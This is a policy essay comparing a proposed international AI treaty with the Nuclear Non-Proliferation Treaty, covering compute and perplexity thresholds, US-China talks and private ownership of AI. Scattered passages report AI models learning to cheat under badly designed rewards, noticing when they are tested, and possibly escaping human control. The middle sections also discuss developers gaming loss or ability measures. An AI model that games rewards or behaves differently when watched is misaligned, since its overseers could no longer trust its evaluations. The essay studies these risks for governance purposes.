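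In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026) responded in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing, coordination and help for countries to build their own capacity, and said the situation needed practical solutions. The leaders asked for both restraint and assistance, which the NPT also combines, but asking for them falls far short of agreeing to exchange one for the other.

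In the same week, American lawmakers introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). MIRI's draft, by contrast, would allow superintelligence once developers could build it safely. Miotti urged governments not to wait for another warning in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had also made commitments on slowing down, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Together these statements weaken the claim that only a few researchers take the danger seriously, but they do not show that any government would accept inspections or give up its lead.

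Other advocates cite past successes in governing global risks. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the world's chemical weapons inspectors, give nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as examples in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Time, 2026).

The nuclear example looked weaker by then, after the failed review conference and the end of New START. In *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that governments can rebuild the old treaty-based approach now that there are three nuclear "peers" with unresolved political disputes. But it also thinks that worries about AI have created momentum for cooperation. It suggests seeking agreements on the use of AI in nuclear forces, where progress may be easier than on AI or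 nuclear weapons alone.

The NPT's troubles are a stronger argument for giving a treaty continued support than for doing without one. Emery-Xu and his co-authors attribute the NPT's success to the major powers, which made non-proliferation central to their foreign policy. Boudreaux and colleagues, in another work that Hatz reviews, say the NPT became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both saw an advantage in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that a similar AI agreement is likely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

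### What a poor analogy can still teach

Hatz argues that nuclear history can be useful even where the technologies differ, and finds that many researchers do not treat it as a template. Some borrow its concepts. One proposal, for example, adapts mutual assured destruction (the idea that neither side attacks because both would be destroyed) to a world where rivals could sabotage each other's AI projects. Others use early plans for international control of atomic energy to show that governments have seriously considered ideas as ambitious as a shared monopoly on advanced AI.

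In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and warn that rivals will not consider an AI plan fair if it locks in one country's lead.

That warning applies most directly to the chip plans, which the United States and its allies would run. Belfield expects the AI agency would probably begin without China. He answers the charge of antagonism by arguing that export controls already deny China advanced chips, while his agreement would at least offer a way to regain access. China might therefore prefer the plan to current policy, but it would still have to satisfy an agency that its rivals had set up.

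Hatz's favourable verdict on the analogy calls for some caution because of how the review chose its sources. It excluded works that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, and works that made no recommendations for AI. Researchers who think the comparison is useless have little reason to write a study that would qualify. The review is therefore good evidence of how people use nuclear history, but weaker evidence that their recommendations would work.

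## What exactly would states give up?

An AI agreement needs a rule that separates forbidden AI from the rest. The NPT has no such rule for nuclear weapons. Article II bans "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", but the treaty does not define either term or "manufacture". Governments could accept this because a finished bomb is easy to recognise and the material for one is scarce. Dangerous AI has neither feature, so drafters have to choose some other property to measure.

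### How practice filled the gap

The NPT's negotiators could have borrowed a definition of a nuclear weapon from the Treaty of Tlatelolco, signed in 1967, which describes one as a device that can release nuclear energy in an uncontrolled way and has features suited to war. West Germany's ambassador discussed how to define a nuclear weapon with the American negotiator William Foster in January 1967, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1967). The United States later told its allies that the NPT would cover bombs and warheads but not the missiles and aircraft that carry them.

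"Manufacture" was harder to define because making a bomb takes many steps. In 1966 Sweden's delegate, Alva Myrdal, compared the process to a long ladder and asked which rung the treaty should block. Banning only the last step would let a country come within weeks of a bomb, but banning an early one, such as enrichment, would rule out much of civilian nuclear energy.

In July 1968, Foster told a Senate committee what the United States would count as manufacturing a nuclear weapon. An appendix to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* covers his remarks, now known as the Foster criteria. He doubted that any general definition could cover every case, so he gave examples. Building a prototype counted, and so did making parts usable only in a nuclear explosive. Enriching uranium or stockpiling plutonium for a peaceful programme did not, as long as inspectors had access.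 In other cases, evidence that a country was working towards a bomb would tend to show a violation.

A test based on purpose is flexible, but inspectors cannot measure intentions. In 2022 they found a discrepancy in the amount of uranium that Iran had moved from a laboratory. Some of that uranium was metal, the form used in a bomb's core. Iran corrected its accounts in 2024, and the IAEA considered the discrepancy resolved, but the correction showed that Iran had understated how much uranium the laboratory held. A later edition of the Congressional Research Service report quotes American ambassador Laura Holgate asking whether some metal was still missing and what Iran had used it for.

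The IAEA relies mainly on counting material. Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. Iran's missing 440 kilograms of uranium, enriched to 60 percent, contain about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or about ten bombs' worth by this measure.

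*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* warns against reading these figures as the minimum needed for a bomb. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, while each South African bomb used about twice the amount given for uranium. Owning a significant quantity also does not break the treaty. Japan keeps more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium at home, over a thousand times the IAEA's figure, and inspectors monitor it.

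A country can therefore lawfully stop just short of a bomb, as an American official warned Italy in 1967. According to the National Security Archive, officials at Australia's Atomic Energy Commission believed when the treaty opened for signature that they could build a weapon "on short notice". Joining the treaty would not have taken that ability away. Iran went further up Myrdal's ladder. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a bomb before the end of 2003, but that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies. The agency's board closed the investigation without deciding whether Iran had broken Article II.

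Inspectors deal with this problem by trying to detect diversion early enough for governments to react. For separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, they aim to detect it within about a month. This helps only if the remaining steps to a bomb take long enough for someone to intervene.

### Training compute

Most plans for AI start with training compute. MIRI's draft sets two compute thresholds:

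| Size of training run | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |

The ban would apply to models well below today's frontier, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They set the threshold low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

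An inspector with access to a data centre can estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and how long they ran. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that speed, about 29,000 of them running for 100 days would perform 10²⁶ operations.

Compute is a less reliable guide to danger. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes this to better algorithms, and thinks a developer that placed no limits on its research might stay at the frontier without using more than that in any single training run. California and New York both use 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models count as frontier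 models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP instead. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times as much, and that the lower threshold would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). His figure can be right for some companies even though most Claude models used less than a tenth of it. But if equally capable models differ that much in compute, a single threshold could stop an inefficient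 developer but not an efficient one.

A fixed threshold also loosens over time. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If that continued, MIRI's ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would change in effect as follows:

| Years after the ban starts | Compute that a 10²⁴ FLOP run would have needed at the start | Compute needed to match a 10²⁴ FLOP run from the start |
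|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

After three years, a developer could legally train a model that would have taken 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the ban began, more than most of the 2026 Claude models used. A model at the original limit would by then need only 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so nobody would have to approve or monitor its training. The compute needed to train it would fall below the monitoring threshold after about two years and seven months, much sooner than at the threefold rate that Scher et al. cite.

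To keep the ban equally strict, governments would have to divide the threshold by six every year. That rate comes from a period without restrictions on research, and MIRI's proposed restrictions are meant to slow it. The IAEA has never had to keep lowering its threshold for plutonium. It has used essentially the same significant quantities since the 1970s, because better engineering does not keep sharply reducing the amount needed for a bomb.

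### Number of chips

Counting chips is simpler than checking what each one has done. MIRI's draft would allow groups of up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored buildings. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and almost five years to reach 10²⁴. An owner could therefore hide a run large enough to need approval, but could not easily hide one large enough to be banned.

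Measuring in H100 equivalents adjusts for faster chips but not for better algorithms. In the third year of the example, the 16 chips would need just over eight days to match a 10²⁴ FLOP run from the start of the ban. Large projects would also become easier to hide, because two years of sixfold annual gains would cut the number of chips needed to match the 10²⁶ FLOP run from 29,000 to about 800.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. A commenter replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. Inspectors have some time left if those abilities need far more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but nobody has established that they do.

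Counting chips also doesn't show what they are used for. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's chip time that goes to making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, and more chip time goes to serving customers. Their limit would also cover experiments, which a limit on single training runs misses. They think strict auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent, but auditors would first have to agree on which work counts as making AI more capable.

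### Measured abilities

A rule could apply directly to what a model can do, which is what governments fear. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers already name dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training make biological or nuclear weapons. Testers can have novices attempt a simulated version of the task, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often they succeed. A threshold based on such abilities would not become obsolete as algorithms improve, because the harm it describes stays the same.

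A model's abilities are hard to measure. Testers can show that a model has an ability, but when they don't find one, they may only have failed to draw it out. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. The funder Open Philanthropy warned in a call for research proposals that ability tests were not on track to fill the role that safety rules gave them. Testing also comes after training, so a treaty that relied on it could forbid a model's use but not prevent its creation.

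Researchers can combine many tests into a single score. The reference page *Epoch AI* describes one such score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's own version relies mostly on private tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Governments would need tests that all of them trusted, but if they published the questions, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them.

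### Perplexity as a yardstick

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use a measure taken before a model is finished. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually follow. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and one that gave each a quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Developers usually report the logarithm, which they call the loss. For a text of N tokens, where p is the probability given to each correct token,

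loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expects "transformative capabilities" to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test text (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*), though he does not know what those capabilities will be.

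OpenAI's latest internal model was close to that range, with a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times faster than before. At that rate, the loss would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after the November model.

A limit on perplexity has a clear advantage over a limit on compute because it still applies at the same point if a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same perplexity with a sixth of the computing power. Perplexity also covers broad ability in one number, and developers can measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

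Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as the basis for a limit. His strongest objection is that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. He compares four OpenAI models using Anthropic's index of abilities:

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
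| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. The scores come from a competitor's index, but all four models are OpenAI's, so bias in favour of Claude would not explain the differences between their scores.

Developers could also evade a limit by making a model's loss look worse. According to 机器之心, Kaplan mentions changing the final phase of pretraining or the format of the test data, which need not harm the finished product. Customers do not pay for low loss, so this would cost a company little. Making a model look weak on ability tests, however, would mean either selling a worse product or lying. Davidmanheim partly disagrees, and thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most other measures unless a developer deliberately sabotages it.

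Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. As evidence, which he calls preliminary, he gives misbehaviour scores for four Claude models trained in similar ways. The scores fall from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest, and lower is better. But the largest model was the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which could explain some of its good behaviour.

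Independent evidence supports his point about reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied models that anyone can download and found that ability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as ability at the frontier of such models. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The limit would still go out of date, though more slowly than a compute threshold.

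Comparisons between companies also need care because scores depend on how each developer splits text into tokens, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 200, the second model's loss per token will be half as large. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would correct this, but governments would still have to agree on a test text and keep it out of every company's training data.

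Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with ability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. This combination would probably indicate danger better than any single number, but it would be harder to write into a treaty because governments would have to decide what to do when the measures gave conflicting results.

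### Research and superintelligence

A ban on certain types of research, like the one in MIRI's draft, would address the cause of the drift in compute thresholds. Inspectors under the draft would also check that medium-sized training runs used only methods from an approved list, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of forbidden research.

Such a ban has the same weakness as Foster's test of purpose. A researcher might develop a more efficient algorithm only to help a hospital run a diagnostic tool cheaply, but the same algorithm might also bring superintelligence closer. Inspectors can interview scientists, but interviews will reveal less as AI systems do more of the research. The list of forbidden topics would also need frequent revision, because it can't include methods that haven't been invented yet.

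A ban on superintelligence targets the danger most directly and needs no updating. But there is no agreed test for superintelligence, and a definition that requires AI to exceed humans at nearly every task could leave out a system that was superhuman only at hacking or weapons design. A country could also stop just short of superintelligence, with AI that can automate AI research. Scher and his co-authors want to halt development before that point, so their draft states the ban as its aim and relies mainly on limits on compute, chips and research to achieve it.

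### A bomb is separate from a reactor

A country that gives up nuclear weapons can keep its power stations, because turning reactor fuel into a weapon takes further steps that inspectors can watch for, such as extracting plutonium and shaping it into a core. The main civilian technology that countries had to give up was the peaceful nuclear explosive, which the NPT treats like a bomb.

An AI model has no such separation between peaceful and harmful uses. A model that helps a company find flaws in its own software can also help a criminal find flaws in someone else's, and the user only has to type a different request. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with a copy of its weights can retrain it to comply. The specialised systems that MIRI's draft would still allow are easier to separate by use.

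For general-purpose AI, states would therefore have to either give up useful models along with dangerous ones, or allow the models and control how people use them. Scher and his co-authors prefer to stop training early. They argue that once a model exists that is dangerous to run, inspectors would have to monitor everyday use as well as training, which would be much more intrusive.

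## Would the United States and China sponsor such a treaty, and what would they give up?

Neither the United States nor China has offered to sponsor an AI treaty. In the autumn of 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI, to warn each other about serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions. These agreements don't limit how capable either country's AI may become. The two countries share some of the worries that brought the United States and the Soviet Union together in 1968, but each still hopes to gain an advantage over the other.

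### Official positions in late 2026

In a 2026 White House memo, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Chinese groups were stealing American companies' most advanced AI on an industrial scale (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). By September the two governments had nevertheless held a first dialogue on AI (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

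The U.S. and Chinese official texts use different names for the talks. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council announcing an "AI Dialogue". The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Trump administration uses that term for AI in general, so the dialogue is not a negotiation about whether to build systems far beyond human ability.

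Trump's statements on AI guardrails have varied. On the day of the September talks, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). When he met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A day later, he said that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails" (discussed in jacquesthibs' *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026).

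Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave one detail about the guardrails, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would go further than a 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no military agreement. It reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control.

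Before the summit, Bessent had also said that he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

*如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"; Qing Yuan [青原], 2026), published on 16 November in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that in an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid improvement, AI could develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. But jacquesthibs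 cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it does not call for slowing down.

Qing Yuan's recommendations are much milder than the warning. Because a broad agreement is unlikely soon, Qing Yuan recommends that governments begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Cooperation on these might build trust, but it would not require either country to change how it develops frontier AI.

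### Which dangers do they share?

The clearest worry the two countries share is misuse of AI by outsiders. Qing Yuan describes attacks in 2026 in which criminals used AI to break into water and electricity systems in several cities, and investigators had to trace them through several countries. Bessent also complains about cyberattacks, although he blames "dangerous" Chinese models for some of them. In September Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026).

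The wish to keep dangerous AI models from criminals resembles the superpowers' wish to keep the bomb from other countries, but it is harder to act on. The United States could restrain West Germany, which depended on American protection, but neither Washington nor Beijing has that leverage over a criminal with a downloaded model. To stop such people, the two governments would have to control what their own developers release.

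The superpowers worried about nuclear accidents and unauthorised launches, but they faced nothing quite like the danger of losing control of an AI system that pursues its own goals. If advanced AI poses that danger, the United States and China each have reason to fear their own success in building it as well as the other's. That would be a better reason for restraint at home than the superpowers had in 1968, provided that leaders believe it.

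The third common interest is in avoiding a halt by one country alone. MIRI argues that if the leading country halted by itself, the second-place country would catch up and carry on. A joint halt would still require expensive monitoring of everyone outside it, and researchers might move to countries with no restrictions. Small countries would hesitate to join because they have little intelligence capacity and the expense would be large relative to their economies. The United States and China could pay for most of the early monitoring.

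The United States and China could also apply more pressure together than either could alone. Most countries with many advanced chips rely heavily on trade with one or both of them, so a country cut off by both would have few alternatives. Coe and Vaynman's account of superpower collusion rests on this reasoning, which applies at least as well to AI. If the United States imposed restrictions alone, buyers could turn to Chinese suppliers, as some countries turned to France and West Germany for nuclear plants in the 1970s.

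Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, wants the United States and China to agree on a minimum standard covering both loss of control and misuse. In an interview published by 澎湃新闻 (*米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, 2026), he suggests starting with ways to detect and respond to incidents and bringing in other countries later. The channel agreed in September fits his first step. He also thinks real restraint has to be mutual, because nobody has much reason to slow down while one side is free to continue.

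### Why both countries are still racing

Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT grew out of mutual vulnerability. When the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946, only the United States had the bomb. By 1968, when the NPT opened for signature, each superpower could destroy the other. Boudreaux and colleagues think the major powers still lack a shared idea of stability in AI.

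The history fits this argument, but the superpowers did not need equal arsenals to be vulnerable to each other. In 1968, the United States still had about three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. China would therefore not have to match American AI before a treaty became possible, but both governments would have to believe that a larger lead would not make them safe.

They do not appear to believe this yet. Bessent says the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American companies to keep their lead. A closer race would not necessarily be safer. Stafford and colleagues, in a model that Hatz summarises, found that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and that safety work can increase overall risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

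A simple calculation shows how hopes of winning can keep a race going. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to a country, losing costs it 10, and a catastrophe that strikes everyone costs it 100. If both countries halt, each gets zero. For a country that expects to win with probability p and puts the chance of catastrophe at x, racing is worth

(1 − x)(20p − 10) − 100x

The country prefers a joint halt when this is negative. The numbers are only illustrative.

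| Chance of winning the country gives itself | Risk of catastrophe above which it prefers a joint halt |
|---|---|
| 50% | Any risk at all |
| 70% | 3.8% |
| 90% | 7.4% |

Each country may think it has a 70 percent chance of winning the AI race. They cannot both be right, but if each puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent, both will race. Miailhe cites an estimate of 20 percent, which he attributes to AI pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. At that level, even a country certain of winning would rather stop. In this example, a government that keeps racing must either think the risk is much lower or doubt that its rival would really halt. Scientific evidence could change its estimate of the risk, but only inspections or some other way of checking could change its doubt about its rival.

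American chip controls are another obstacle because they target China, which would have to be the other sponsor. In late November the H200, which Bessent called second-tier, was the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence. The Commerce Department had tightened the rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to strain relations. Qing Yuan blames "individual countries" for unilateral export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations.

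The United States could offer to relax its chip export controls in exchange for limits on Chinese AI. But more chips would make it easier for China to break those limits, so American negotiators would want inspections first. The offer may also lose value over time. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry, though he thought that industry was probably many years behind.

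Roytburg reports that China is courting other countries with open-source AI. When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, users abroad can run the model without asking the Chinese or US government. An AI version of Article I, the NPT's ban on transferring nuclear weapons, would require China to stop publishing its most capable models. China would give up a source of influence that the Soviet Union did not have with nuclear weapons, because Soviet leaders did not want to give them to other countries.

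China has also begun to offer benefits without asking for restraint in return. It promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in 2026. Qing Yuan calls for providing developing countries with computing power, training and simple applications. Those countries have less reason to accept an American-led bargain if they can get much of the technology from China.

On AI, the United States and China are closer to where the superpowers were on nuclear weapons in 1961 than in 1968. The superpowers voted for the Irish resolution in 1961 while disagreeing about what "control" of nuclear weapons meant, and they needed almost seven more years to settle a treaty. The United States and China now both favour human control of AI, but they have not agreed on what it would require of their developers. Their common interest looks strong enough to support warnings about incidents and perhaps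 action against criminals. It does not yet extend to limiting their own frontier AI or to stopping other countries from acquiring it, and China is helping some countries to do so.

### Have major powers ever given up something this useful?

Countries asked to forgo frontier AI would want to know what the leading countries were giving up. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that the leading countries would give up much. They find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The most obvious possible counterexamples are biological weapons and missile defence.

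President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. The United States destroyed its stockpile. It could do without biological weapons because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and because biological weapons were slow, depended on the weather and could infect the attacker's own side. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly expanded its programme, as Russia admitted in 1992. The convention had no inspectors to detect the violation.

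Missile defence is a better counterexample. The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed each superpower two defensive sites, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. It also banned developing or testing defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The treaty lasted thirty years, even though no other weapon could shoot down incoming missiles.

Defenders of the claim can answer that the superpowers accepted a real limit, but on a technology that neither could yet use to win a war. The missile defences of the time worked poorly, and an attacker could overwhelm them by adding warheads. The superpowers could also protect themselves by threatening retaliation. The United States closed its only missile-defence site in 1976, months after completing it, and left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, when it wanted to build a wider defence.

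Neither case refutes the claim, partly because "ready substitute" is a flexible term. If retaliation counts as a substitute for shooting down a missile, it is hard to think of a weapon without one. There have also been few powerful military technologies, so the lack of a clear precedent is a reason to doubt restraint but doesn't prove it impossible.

Whether the United States and China would sponsor an AI treaty depends a lot on what their leaders think they would be giving up. An AI system that finds weaknesses in an enemy's networks and speeds up military research would be hard to give up because it has no obvious substitute. A superintelligence that nobody can control would endanger the country that built it, much as a disease used as a weapon can spread back to the army that released it. Governments that saw superintelligence this way would lose little by renouncing it, especially if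 they could keep specialised AI for many of the same tasks.

### A halt, a ceiling or a promise

| Restraint | What the leaders give up at the start | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Full halt | Building more capable frontier AI | Biological Weapons Convention |
| Evolving ceilings | Going beyond an agreed level of ability | SALT and START |
| Promise to negotiate later | Nothing | Article VI |

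A full halt, as in MIRI's draft, would be the most convincing offer to other countries, because the leading countries would accept the same ban as everyone else. It would also require the most trust. A country that believed it could reach superintelligence before anyone stopped it might rush to do so, and MIRI concedes that others might then abandon the agreement and join the race. MIRI therefore recommends building commitments gradually, beginning with transparency and methods of verification. The biological weapons ban shows the danger of leaving these out, and a hidden superintelligence programme could matter far more than a hidden anthrax programme did.

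Evolving ceilings would let the leaders continue up to an agreed level of ability, then wait until they had met conditions for going further. The "common limits" that Pachocki of OpenAI proposed for developers are one version. Governments would still have to choose a measure that developers could not easily get around. SALT I, for example, froze the number of missile launchers but not warheads, and both superpowers responded by putting more warheads on each missile.

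A ceiling would also affect the two countries unequally. Suppose the United States reached it in January and China in September. The United States would have to wait at the limit for eight months while China caught up. This might produce the stability that Boudreaux and colleagues think is missing, but American officials would have to agree in advance to give up their lead. They would also want assurance that China would stop at the same point. China could block any increase if raising the ceiling required both governments' consent, but if each government could decide for itself, the ceiling would not restrain either of them for long.

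Of the three, a promise to negotiate later is the most like Article VI and the easiest for the United States and China to accept. The dialogue they set up in September already comes close to it, but they have not promised other countries that the talks will lead to limits. They could add that promise without delaying any training runs.

The record of Article VI suggests that a promise like this can precede real restraint but may do little to bring it about soon. The world's nuclear arsenals nearly doubled in the treaty's first sixteen years. The large cuts came later, when the United States and the Soviet Union had their own reasons to end the arms race. Large language models have existed for less than sixteen years. If the leading AI countries took that long to move from talks to limits, the systems that worried other countries when they signed would be long out of date, and the leading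 countries might already have built the systems the treaty was meant to prevent.

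## Can governments bargain over technology that private companies hold?

Governments can bargain over technology that private companies hold if they first have the legal power to control what the companies do. They already make treaty promises about privately owned reactors and chemical plants. For frontier AI, governments still lack much of that power. In June 2026 the United States cut off access to two AI models within hours, but Congress has not clearly authorised officials to stop a company from training a model or to make it serve other countries.

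The nuclear-weapon states could promise to give up warheads without any company's consent, but companies own most frontier AI models, the chips that train them and the cloud services that deliver them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 60 experts, says that private ownership limits the American government's direct influence over how AI develops. Some participants suggested relying on existing corporate and tort law. But tort law mainly compensates people after harm occurs, so it would do little to support a treaty meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

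### Companies in the nuclear trade

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to build and run reactors under government licence. In an official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, Buck credits the act with making an American nuclear industry possible and letting the country share its technology abroad. Before a company could sell a reactor to a foreign buyer, the US and the buyer's government had to sign an Agreement for Cooperation.

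Article III of the NPT binds only states, but a state that let its companies export enrichment equipment without safeguards would break it. Governments therefore require exporters to obtain permits. In early 1975 the American engineering company Bechtel offered Brazil a package of power stations and an enrichment plant. *We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency* (Patti and Spektor, 2020) reports that the State Department immediately ruled out the technology transfer, partly because Brazil had not joined the treaty. A permit system can stop a sale like this one, but it cannot make a company sell, and a government might need to compel a sale to keep a promise like Article IV's.

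### The enrichment contracts of 1974

A government that owned the technology could not always supply it either. In the early 1970s American companies sold reactors abroad, but the Atomic Energy Commission enriched the fuel in three government plants. Its agreements promised other countries "equitable access", which officials had explained as first come, first served. By mid-1974, according to a 1975 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the commission had signed contracts or received requests to fuel 364,000 megawatts of power stations but could supply only about 320,000.

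The commission suspended new long-term contracts in June, but made exceptions for Egypt, Israel and Iran because President Nixon had promised them fuel. When it lifted the suspension on 6 August, it also departed from its first-come, first-served rule, which would have given Western Europe one firm contract of the 33 it requested and Japan 25 of 27. Officials moved five of Japan's to France, West Germany and Spain. All 15 American requests received firm contracts. Of the 78 foreign requests, 45 received only conditional contracts, which depended on regulators approving the reuse of plutonium as fuel. Two of the 45 were for Brazilian reactors.

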